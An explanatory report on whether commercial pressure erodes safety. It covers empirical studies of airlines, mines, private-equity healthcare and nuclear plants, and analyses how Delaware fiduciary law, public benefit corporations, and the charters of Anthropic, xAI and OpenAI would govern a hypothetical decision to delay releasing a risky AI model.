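A study of airlines supports the idea that safety risk is highest when a company is close to its profit target. Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, accidents became 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's results departed from its profit goal, in either direction. This partly conflicts with Rose, who would expect an airline far below its goal to be among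 the most dangerous. Both could be right about different airlines and decades. If Madsen is right, managers take more risks when a small saving would decide whether they reach the goal than when it is out of reach.

High demand puts a different pressure on safety. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied US metal mines, whose income depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially. When a mine received more cash without a change in the value of its output, injuries fell. These results are compatible because spare cash pays for safety, while a high price makes each hour of stopped production more expensive. In these mines, the second effect was larger.

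AI companies resemble a mine in a boom more than a struggling airline. In the delay case, the $2 billion cost of the ninety-day wait is lost income, and that loss grows with demand for the product. A company with plenty of investors' money can therefore be under more pressure to hurry than a poor one.

### Private-equity ownership

Private-equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit within a few years. They owned under 1% of US nursing homes in 2005 and 9% in 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes*. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) used data on more than seven million patients and found that private-equity ownership raised patients' death rate during their stay and the ninety days after it by 11%.

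A plain comparison of death rates would have been misleading because the private-equity homes admitted healthier patients. Gupta and colleagues addressed this by using distance, since people tend to choose a home nearby, and whether the nearest one has a private-equity owner should have little to do with how ill they are. They also compared each home before and after its purchase. Their result depends on the assumption that living near a private-equity home affects a patient's survival only through the choice of home. They found lower nurse staffing and poorer compliance with care standards after a purchase, which makes a causal reading more plausible.

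Most US nursing homes are run for profit. Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) explains that this allowed the researchers to compare private-equity homes with other for-profit homes. The profit motive alone therefore cannot explain the extra deaths. Something about private-equity owners in particular must matter, perhaps their debt or their plan to sell soon.

The industry's trade group disputed the finding. It cited a 2018 paper that found homes owned by private equity performed no worse and a 2020 paper that found they had fewer Covid-19 outbreaks, according to Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*. Gupta and colleagues themselves describe the effects as "nuanced", with harm to some patients but not all.

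### How one study separates cause from correlation

*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) examined what happened to patients after private-equity firms bought 51 US hospitals. The study counted complications that arose in hospital, such as falls and infections, using the hospitals' claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

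The study compared each purchased hospital with up to eight others that no private-equity firm had bought. These matched it in region, type of ownership and teaching status, and were close to it in size. There were 259 comparison hospitals in all. The study covered up to three years before and up to three years after each purchase, leaving out the year of the purchase. The raw figures for infections after certain operations show why the study needed all four numbers.

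| Infections per 10,000 stays for surgery | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased hospitals | 10.8 | 21.6 | +10.8 |
| Comparison hospitals | 17.5 | 12.6 | −4.9 |

Kannan and colleagues subtracted the change in infections at the other hospitals from the change at the purchased hospitals, which gives 15.7. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the two groups and any trend they share. Comparing the groups only in the later years gives a gap of 9.0 infections, which doesn't account for the purchased hospitals' lower starting rate. Infections rose by 10.8 at the purchased hospitals, but that figure alone leaves out the decline elsewhere.

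The comparison works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the purchases. Nobody can observe that directly, but the researchers found no significant difference in the trends for complications in the years before. They also adjusted for patients' age, sex, race, existing illnesses and income (judged by eligibility for Medicaid, the programme for the poor). After adjustment, surgical infections showed a rise of 16.0. Because relatively few patients had these operations, the plausible range ran from a fall of 2.3 to a rise of 34.2, so this result alone could be due to chance.

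The estimated increase in all complications combined is more certain. They rose by 4.6 per 10,000 stays (plausible range 2.0 to 7.2), or 25.4% above the earlier level. Infections from tubes placed in large veins rose by 38%, even though the hospitals placed 16% fewer of the tubes. The patients had also become slightly younger and less likely to be poor, which should have made complications rarer.

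One alternative explanation remains, which is that private-equity firms may have chosen to buy hospitals that were about to get worse for reasons that do not appear in the data. Kannan and colleagues therefore say that their findings do not prove causation. Only choosing at random which hospitals were bought would rule this explanation out.

Deaths in hospital fell slightly after the purchases, but the difference had disappeared by thirty days after discharge. The purchased hospitals began sending 12% more patients to other hospitals, so some of the sickest may have died elsewhere. Someone who looked only at deaths in hospital would have concluded that the new owners had improved care.

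### Stock-market listing

There is little evidence on whether a stock-market listing makes a company less safe. A 2020 study described in UCLA Anderson Review found that workers had fewer injuries in the two years after private-equity firms bought their companies and took them off the stock market. One possible reason is that managers no longer had quarterly forecasts to meet. Another is that the new owners planned to sell the companies, and a buyer would inspect the injury record.

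This result differs from those for hospitals and nursing homes, where the same kind of owner was associated with more harm. The difference might arise because a buyer can read a factory's injury log more easily than it can judge how well a nursing home treats confused and frail residents, but nobody has tested that explanation. The companies also changed owners when they left the stock market, so the study cannot isolate the effect of listing. Joining the stock market, as Anthropic did in November 2026, would therefore not necessarily make a company less safe.

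Market pressure does seem to matter once a company is listed. UCLA Anderson Review cites a 2023 study that found injury rates 10% higher at companies under attack from short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. It also cites a 2022 study in which companies close to their earnings forecasts released 15% more toxic pollution. Pollution mostly harms outsiders, so the second result is closer to the worry about AI than the first.

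### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Starting in the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and about half of the country's nuclear reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with those that stayed under price regulation, using the same difference-in-differences method as the hospital study.

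Safety did not get worse on any of the four measures: unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. If anything, it improved. The reactors also ran more of the time, which might have been expected to produce more accidents. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the sales raised output by ten percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

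Hausman explains the result by the cost of an outage. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner earns a large margin on every hour it runs. To take invented figures, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that earns $20 on each megawatt-hour loses $480,000 each day it is idle. Good maintenance protects profit because a malfunction can shut the plant for weeks, and the regulator can keep it shut if it judges the plant unsafe. A regulated utility had less reason to avoid outages, because it could recover its costs through the prices it charged.

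The improvement is doubtful. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods used to study unplanned shutdowns. The effect became much smaller, and it was statistically insignificant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in *Comment* (2019). Even on Lei and Tsai's figures, competition did not make the reactors measurably less safe, which contradicts a general rule that profit drives out safety.

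The American experience may not apply elsewhere. Benson (2019) looked at nuclear plants worldwide in *Unbundling the Atom* and found that the effect of market reforms on reliability varied widely, with the clearest gains in the United States and Canada. Reliability is not the same as safety, but Hausman's explanation depends on owners responding to the cost of an outage, and owners in some countries apparently responded less.

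Hausman cautions that the data contain no nuclear catastrophe, so the study relies on the assumption that small and large failures rise and fall together. Hausman also notes that limited liability still weakens owners' reasons to prevent a disaster, and that the result might not hold at a plant close to retirement, whose owner has few future profits to protect.

### When profit and safety align

The nuclear result and the results on injuries are compatible, because companies guard against the harms they expect to pay for. Caskey and Ozel found that the link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker where injuries cost the company more, which was the case in heavily unionised industries, in states with expensive workers' compensation insurance, and at companies that rely on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. According to UCLA Anderson Review, injury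 rates at companies under earnings pressure were more than 6% lower where unions were strong and 4.8% lower where insurance was expensive.

A penalty has to be large enough to affect decisions, however. Medicare reduces payments to hospitals with many complications, yet complications still rose after the private-equity purchases. Timing also matters, because skipping a repair saves money this quarter, while the injury, lawsuit and higher insurance premium may come years later, perhaps after the owner has sold the business.

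A nuclear regulator solves part of this problem by acting on malfunctions, without waiting for a meltdown. The same approach would change the delay case, where shareholders are $1.3 billion better off if the company releases at once. Suppose a regulator could withdraw a poorly tested model for a year. At the same cost per day as the original delay, the withdrawal would cost about $8 billion. If the ninety days of testing removed the risk of withdrawal, a 16% chance of withdrawal without testing would be enough to make shareholders prefer to wait. The company is worth far more than $8 billion, so limited liability would not shield its shareholders from the penalty.

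The threat of losing next year's income restrains an owner only while the owner expects a profitable future. An AI company that believes it will be finished if a rival gets ahead is in much the same position as the owner of a nuclear plant near closure, so the threat would restrain it less.

### How far the results carry to AI

The studies mostly measure harm to people who can put financial pressure on the company. Workers can demand higher pay for dangerous jobs or leave, and passengers can choose another airline. A stranger harmed by a misused AI model can't apply such pressure beforehand. If companies neglect the safety of people who can pressure them, they will probably neglect the safety of outsiders more. That inference is reasonable, but researchers can't test it with the injury data.

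AI also lacks a settled measure of safety. An injury that keeps a worker home for a day means much the same in every factory, but AI companies disagree about what counts as a dangerous model or a serious incident. Counting reported incidents would not solve this, because a company that reports many may simply be more honest than its competitors. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* found that closer local monitoring of French nuclear stations led managers to report more incidents but not to take significantly more care. Rose likewise found that large airlines reported more incidents in profitable years but did not have more accidents.

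Finding a comparison group for AI companies is harder still. Kannan and colleagues could match 51 hospitals with 259 similar ones. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and they differ in almost every respect. They also all face the same race at the same time, so there is no equally advanced group free of commercial pressure to compare them with.

Even with a perfect comparison, disasters are too rare for counting them to be a practical way to measure safety. A researcher would need about 2,000 models released immediately and another 2,000 released after testing to have an 80% chance of detecting the delay case's fall in risk, from 1% to 0.3%, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. About 26 of those releases would end in disaster. AI researchers will have to rely on warning signs, as Hausman did with malfunctions and fires, and hope that those signs rise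 and fall with the risk of disaster.

Earnings pressure was associated with about 12% more injuries. If pressure raised the chance of disaster in the delay case by the same proportion, the chance would rise from 0.3% to about 0.34%, adding $0.18 billion in expected harm to outsiders. The delay case assumes that an early release more than triples the chance and adds $3.5 billion in expected harm. Nothing in the injury studies supports an effect that large. But the studies report averages over hundreds of companies, which can hide a few managers who cut something vital. Cohn and Wardlaw mention a 2005 explosion that killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery, which US investigators blamed partly on a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

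The studies also do not show what anyone knew, so they cannot be used to distinguish deliberate commercial overrides from neglect. Caskey and Ozel think managers under pressure more often lose sight of safety than knowingly sacrifice it, because the target is close and the injury seems remote. Madsen also doubts that airline managers consciously trade safety for profit. If neglect at AI companies mostly works this way, a legal duty that forbids directors to put profit first will miss much of it, because the directors may sincerely believe they never put profit first.

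## How much profit directors may give up for safety

Delaware law broadly requires directors to pursue profit, but it lets them wait for the money to arrive. Many executives believe that they must maximise profit, which overstates what a court will do to a board that earns less than it could. If they were right, a board that held a model back to protect outsiders would breach its duty. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), a law firm's note to clients, describes a duty to maximise profit as the traditional rule.

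### Shareholders' wealth as the goal

The best-known case is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, decided by the Michigan Supreme Court in 1919. Henry Ford, who controlled the carmaker, had stopped paying special dividends although the company had tens of millions of dollars to spare. He wanted to cut prices and build a huge new plant, and said he aimed to employ more people and spread the benefits of industry. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The court held that a company exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to block the new plant, because judges are not business experts. A decision about when to release a product is, like the decision to build the plant, about how to run the business.

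The legal scholar Lynn Stout argued in 2008 that the Michigan court's statement about profit in *Dodge v. Ford* was a passing remark and that law schools should stop teaching the case. Delaware's courts are not bound by that ruling, but they have taken a view similar to the Michigan court's. *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) concerned Craigslist, which gave away most of its classified advertisements and earned far less than it could have. eBay owned about 28% of the company. The two controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, adopted a "poison pill", a device that makes it prohibitively expensive for an unwelcome shareholder to buy more shares. They told the court that they were protecting Craigslist's public-service culture. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck down the pill, though it did not make Craigslist charge for more advertisements. Its chancellor, William Chandler, wrote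 that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders.

The same court was blunter in July 2026, when it described ordinary directors in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* as acting "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization" (quoted in Gadinis 2026). The remark did not decide the case, which was about a public benefit corporation, but it is consistent with the Craigslist ruling.

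Directors' duties also extend only to shareholders' wealth in the company itself. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should consider the harm Meta did to the rest of the economy, because most of its investors hold shares in many companies. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit and held that directors serve stockholders as owners of that one company. In the delay case, suppose $200 billion of the $500 billion in damage fell on other companies that the same shareholders owned. The delay would then be worth another $1.4 billion to them, enough to make them slightly better off waiting, but the directors would have no duty to count that gain.

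### Long-run profit and the business judgment rule

None of these cases requires the profit to arrive by a particular time. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs baseball team complained that its president, Philip Wrigley, was losing money by refusing to install lights for night games, which every other major-league team played. Wrigley allegedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois appeals court dismissed the suit and supplied its own commercial reason for the refusal, that a worse neighbourhood might in the long run keep spectators away and lower the ballpark's value.

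A board that delays a model can offer better reasons than Wrigley did. A dangerous failure could lead customers to leave, a regulator to step in or the company's best researchers to quit. Gadinis points out that Anthropic's biggest clients include banks, insurers and drugmakers, and that it sells them trust and predictability. Caution could plausibly be profitable for such a company.

In the delay case, shareholders lose a net $1.3 billion if the company waits. The company is worth $100 billion, so to justify waiting, directors need only believe a reputation for care will add 1.3% to its value. No court would check the estimate. Under the business judgment rule, courts will uphold almost any delay if the board has read the evidence and honestly thinks the company will eventually benefit.

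Lawyers still disagree about what this freedom means. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued in 2015 that directors may help other people only as a means to stockholders' welfare, even if courts rarely catch them doing otherwise. Stout and others replied that a duty courts almost never enforce is hardly a duty. For a board deciding on a release, the disagreement matters mainly when the directors cannot honestly name any benefit to the company.

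### When directors admit a non-commercial purpose

Ford and the owners of Craigslist were both vulnerable in court because they had openly said they were not trying to make money for shareholders. If the minutes of the company in the delay case record that waiting will protect its reputation with large customers, a suit against the directors would almost certainly fail. If the minutes instead record that waiting will leave shareholders $1.3 billion worse off, that the directors expect no later benefit, and that they are delaying for the public's sake, a shareholder would have a serious argument that the directors knowingly acted against the company's interest. A court could treat that as bad faith, which an exculpation clause does not cover.

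The model stays off the market for ninety days in both versions. The law therefore gives cautious directors a reason to describe safety as a business strategy, even when their real concern is for strangers. But a board that has always justified testing by its commercial value will find it hard to defend tests that have no commercial value.

Delaware law allows companies some open generosity, such as gifts to charity. In *Theodora Holding v. Henderson* (1969), the Court of Chancery asked only whether a gift was reasonable in size, using the limit on tax deductions, then 5% of taxable income, as a guide. If a court treated the $1.3 billion as a gift to the public, the company would need a taxable income of at least $26 billion to stay within 5%. The comparison is loose, because a delayed product is not a donation, but it suggests that directors may give away much less than a long delay would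 cost.

### When the company is for sale

Directors have the least legal protection for putting safety ahead of profit when they sell the company. The rule comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's 1986 ruling in *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). The cosmetics company Revlon faced a hostile bid, and its directors favoured a friendlier buyer that had promised to support the value of notes held by Revlon's creditors. The court held that once a sale had become inevitable, the directors had to get stockholders the best price and could not give up part of it to protect noteholders.

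When a company is sold for cash, directors cannot justify giving up profit for safety by appealing to shareholders' long-run interests, because the shareholders will have no further stake in the company. Suppose one bidder for the company in the delay case offered $101 billion and would release the model at once, while another offered $100 billion and would finish the tests. An ordinary board would have to prefer the first offer, even though it would expose outsiders to $3.5 billion more in expected harm to gain shareholders an extra $1 billion.

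Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 is the usual modern example. Musk offered $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. Twitter's board adopted a poison pill, then accepted the offer ten days later. Gadinis told the Associated Press that the offer was so far above the valuation by the board's advisers that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). This slightly overstates the law. *Revlon* does not oblige a board to put a company up for sale, and directors may turn down a high bid if they reasonably believe the company is worth more. Twitter's directors would have struggled to claim that, and they could not have relied on distrust of the buyer instead.

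### Permission to consider other people

Some legislatures have tried to loosen the rule by telling directors that they may, or must, consider people other than shareholders. Section 172 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to "have regard" to employees, customers, the community and the environment, among other matters. But their goal must still be to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members, meaning its shareholders.

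Enforcement is also weak. In 2023 the environmental group ClientEarth, which owned 27 shares in Shell, tried to sue the oil company's directors under section 172 over their plans for climate change. The High Court refused to let the case continue because the directors were entitled to decide how much weight to give each consideration. A shareholder who sued over an AI release would probably fail for the same reason.

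More than thirty US states, though not Delaware, have constituency statutes. Most of these permit but do not require directors to consider employees, customers or local communities. Legislators passed many of them in the 1980s, when hostile takeovers were closing factories, so sales of companies are a fair test of whether they work. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita, 2021) examined more than a hundred sales of public companies to private-equity buyers in states with such statutes. The directors obtained higher prices for shareholders, and often payments or jobs for executives, but rarely any limit on the buyer's freedom to dismiss staff. Bebchuk and Tallarita had argued a year earlier that directors would bargain this way because they owe their pay and seats to shareholders.

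Directors may be least generous during a sale of the company, since they are about to leave and many are selling their own shares. A board that will still be running the company next year has more reason to care what its staff and customers think. Even so, the directors in the study were legally allowed to protect workers when workers plainly needed protection, and they seldom did. Permission to protect strangers from an AI model would probably have less effect, because strangers don't work at the company and have no union.

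### How a public benefit corporation works

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013 to require directors to weigh interests other than profit, not just permit them to. Under Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a company that chooses this form must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. A public benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. This definition is broad enough to cover both reducing the risk of AI disasters and promoting the arts.

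The directors must then balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. In the delay case, the potential victims are in the second group whatever benefit the charter names. The statute sets no weights or order of priority, so a board is balancing whether it values a stranger's dollar at ninety cents or at ten.

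Courts review directors' balancing decisions leniently. Directors satisfy their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and do not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict, so a founder with billions of dollars in stock can vote on a release. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict who fail to balance the competing interests have not acted in bad faith or disloyally, so an exculpation clause will normally spare them from damages.

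At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement of how well it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them, then assesses its own success. The company does not have to publish the statement or hire anyone to check it, unless its charter or bylaws require either. A board could release a model and see the consequences long before the next statement is due.

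*Drakes Landing* was the first written decision on how these duties apply when control of a company changes hands. Reed Smith, a law firm, recounts that MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, ran short of cash in early 2025. Two of its lenders offered $20 million and proposed to turn their existing loans into shares. The deal would raise their holding from around 25% to nearly 85%, according to *Delaware Chancery* (2026), a post for corporate lawyers. Other stockholders sued. The court held that *Revlon* does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation, who "can and must balance" even in a sale, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) puts it. Such directors could accept the $100 billion bid from the buyer who promised to finish testing.

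The court suggested that it might examine such sales more closely than everyday decisions, but did not work out how. It dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs had not overcome the statute's lenient standard. The dismissal was with prejudice, so they cannot bring the claim again (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The ruling protects cautious directors in such sales, where ordinary law protects them least. The same standard would protect a board that sold to the higher bidder, provided it had weighed the public's interest first.

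### Who can enforce the balance

People the company harms cannot enforce the directors' duty to balance competing interests. Under the statute, directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the public benefit or on the company's effect on them. Someone injured by a badly tested model could still sue in tort, but not over the board's failure to balance those interests. The subchapter also does not give any public official the job of enforcing the duty.

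Only the shareholders are left to sue over the balance, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. For the company in the delay case, worth $100 billion, the threshold would be $2 billion while it was private and $2 million once it was listed. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore greatly reduced the value of shares needed to bring such a suit. A charity worried about AI could in principle buy enough.

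A shareholder that sued on the company's behalf would have to meet the usual conditions for a derivative suit, then show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person would have agreed with them. Since damages are unlikely, the useful remedy would be an order to stop the release, but outsiders often learn of a release only on the day it happens. Most other shareholders who could enforce the duty have no reason to try, because in the delay case they are $1.3 billion better off if the board neglects the public.

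### What Anthropic's charter promises

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since before it had a product to sell. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, states that the public benefit in its charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It also tells investors that the company must balance this purpose against their financial interests. A trust that is meant to have no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors.

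The purpose covers developing AI as well as doing so responsibly, so it can support a release as easily as a delay. A board might conclude that humanity benefits from getting a useful model sooner, or from having a careful company at the front of the field. Anthropic's founders have long held something close to the second view. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes their belief that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A director who sincerely shares that belief can treat revenue as serving both the stockholders and the mission.

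The prospectus also lets Anthropic decide what the promise requires in a given case. Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the company will make development and deployment decisions case by case, and that its assessments "may" lead it to delay a model, restrict access or withhold it. Ortutay reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

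Anthropic can reply that it has already given up revenue for safety. In a letter at the front of the prospectus, its founders say the company held back its most capable model until it had built adequate safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors", as Gadinis quotes it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought instead that the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and noted that Anthropic would not slow the development of its most advanced models unless the rest of the industry did too. The two readings are compatible, because the letter describes a past choice while the rest of the filing avoids committing the company to repeat it. A prospectus exists partly to protect a company from investors who later say that nobody warned them, so vague promises are normal in one, and outsiders can learn little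 from it about what Anthropic will do next time.

### How a company can drop the form

A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Musk's AI company, xAI, incorporated as a Nevada public benefit corporation in 2023 but had dropped that status by May 2024. CNBC reported the change in August 2025, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. After the change, Nevada's constituency statute still let xAI's directors consider the public, but they no longer had to.

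The change may have made little practical difference. Had xAI kept the form, a board that wanted a less restrained chatbot could probably have defended one as good for free expression. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since absorbed xAI, and its June 2026 prospectus promoted an "Unhinged" voice mode for the chatbot Grok. Gadinis attributes the contrast with Anthropic largely to the two companies' businesses, since xAI relies on advertising and a less restrained chatbot holds people's attention.

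Delaware has made it easier for a company to stop being a public benefit corporation. Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) required the approval of two-thirds of the shares to drop the form. It also gave some dissenting shareholders a right of appraisal, which let them have the company buy their shares at a price set by a court. Legislators removed those rules in 2020. Now the directors can propose an ordinary charter amendment and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can approve it, unless the charter sets a higher bar. The reform had a sensible purpose, because companies hesitate to adopt a form they cannot leave. Veeva Systems, a listed software company, became a public benefit corporation in 2021. But the reform also lets a company's directors and largest shareholders remove the duty to balance profit against other interests if both come to see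 it as a burden.

### Both sets of rules in the delay case

An ordinary Delaware board that wants to wait ninety days needs an honest commercial reason worth $1.3 billion. The board of a public benefit corporation can decide to wait without one, and record in its minutes that waiting costs shareholders $1.3 billion but spares outsiders at least $2.8 billion in losses that would remain even after victims collected everything the company has. Directors who care about safety could then argue about the danger itself, without having to present it as a threat to sales.

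An ordinary board that wants to release can point to the $1.3 billion. The board of a public benefit corporation has to balance other interests too, but it can easily justify release because the statute does not say how much weight each interest gets. On these figures, releasing comes out ahead whenever the directors value a dollar of harm to outsiders at less than about 46 cents, which the statute does not forbid. They could also value outsiders' dollars in full and count the benefits of the model. If a hundred million people would each gain $15 from having it ninety days sooner, beyond what they pay for it, the total of $1.5 billion would cancel the whole advantage of waiting.

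Some releases would be so reckless that no sensible person would approve them, but shareholders would usually object to those too. In the delay case, shareholders prefer to wait once testing would lower the chance of disaster by more than two percentage points. The balancing duty matters most below that level, where the public would gain from a delay and the shareholders would not. In those cases, a court will almost always accept the board's decision.

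Directors who delay a release for safety also risk losing their seats. Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, warns that large institutional investors press managers to deliver immediate returns or be replaced, and that this pressure reaches the companies developing AI. Neither the business judgment rule nor the balancing duty stops shareholders from voting out a board that has cost them $1.3 billion. A charter can go further than the statute by barring directors from weighing shareholders' financial interests on questions of safety, as OpenAI's does.

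## Duties owed to a mission: OpenAI's charity and its commercial company

The charter of OpenAI's commercial company forbids its directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety. On those questions, they must serve only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI uses AGI to mean AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. This rule is the closest existing equivalent to a fiduciary duty toward safety. No court has applied it yet, and OpenAI has not published a definition of the questions it covers.

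### How the law enforces a purpose

Fiduciary duties are usually owed to people who can sue over a breach. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), an English court refused to uphold a trust in which a woman had left money for a bishop to spend on "benevolence and liberality". The court held that these aims were too loose to count as charity and that no particular person could have asked a judge to enforce the trust.

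Charities are the main exception. A trust to repair a bridge or feed the poor has a purpose but no fixed list of owners, and English law has enforced such trusts since at least the reign of Elizabeth I. The attorney general, the government's chief lawyer, sues on the public's behalf, and American states inherited this arrangement. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, compares a charity to a friend who cycles the length of Japan to raise money for a threatened library. She may deduct the costs of the trip but may not keep the rest or spend it on something else. Donors and the library's readers normally cannot sue her, so enforcement is left to the attorney general.

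Many states, including Delaware, also allow purpose trusts that are not charities. A trustee holds property for a stated aim, such as the care of a pet, and a person named in the trust document or appointed by a court can enforce the trust. Anthropic used a purpose trust for the body that elects most of its directors.

### The objection that humanity is too broad

Humanity cannot sue to enforce a duty owed to it, and people want different things. In the delay case, the model's first users would gain from an early release, while the victims of any disaster it caused would lose. Loyalty to both groups does not settle which one a director should favour. Latsonas doubts that so broad a duty can "constrain, discipline, or bind at all".

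Charity directors have long faced this problem. A cancer charity must choose between patients who are ill now and research that might save others in twenty years, and courts leave that choice to its directors unless they pocket the money, spend it on another cause or act in bad faith. A duty to a purpose therefore mainly limits what directors may do. It gives them little guidance on how to help humanity, but it forbids them to put an investor's profit first. That would rule out immediate release in the delay case, because the only reason given for it is the shareholders' $2 billion.

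Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call the people who guard a company's mission "agents without principals". Nobody can design a bonus that rewards directors for benefiting humanity, so directors may use this freedom to give up too little profit or far too much. At OpenAI, however, the guardians are accountable to two attorneys general, who can sue them.

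### OpenAI's duties from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its founding certificate stated that the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and irrevocably dedicated the corporation's property to its purpose. OpenAI also registered as a charity with California's attorney general (OpenAI, 2017), which put it under a second state's supervision.

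By 2019 the charity had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power it needed. It created a for-profit company, kept control of it and capped investors' returns. The company's operating agreement ranked the mission above profit in all decisions and included a warning to investors that there might never be any profit. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and former OpenAI employees, pointed out in May 2025 that a public benefit corporation has no such ranking unless its charter includes one.

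In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control of the business, which a public benefit corporation would run while the charity funded work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that the charity had no legal power to agree to this, because it served its purpose by controlling the technology. The attorneys general of Delaware and California were already reviewing the plan and could have gone to court to block it. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the charity in control.

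OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, which held about 26% of the shares in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and had the sole right to appoint its directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in return for not objecting. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns and the charity's right to govern AGI once it existed.

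| Period | Who ran the business | Place of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | The charity | No owners to pay |
| 2019–2025 | A for-profit company under the charity's control | Below the mission in all decisions, with capped returns |
| Since October 2025 | A public benefit corporation whose directors the charity appoints | Excluded on safety and security, balanced against other interests elsewhere |

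The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, is separate from the company's legal charter. In it, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to stop competing with a careful, like-minded project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The attorneys general made the company adopt these principles, but Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

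### The wording of the mission-only rule

Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state's agreement with the charity, the company's directors must "consider only the Mission" on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule expressly includes "all actions and decisions" that members of the charity's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, take in that role. It also covers the company board's own decisions on these issues. Delaware's attorney general obtained the same commitment, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

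The mission covers users and victims because they are part of humanity, even though the words "any other interest" might seem to exclude them along with shareholders.

Neither state's agreement defines a safety or security issue. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", so testing and releasing a dangerous model ought to qualify. It is less clear whether other subjects do. Not For Private Gain regretted in 2025 that the rule did not explicitly extend to lobbying, and has since asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A board resolution from September 2024 and a contract between the charity and the company describe the committee's powers in more detail, but OpenAI has published neither.

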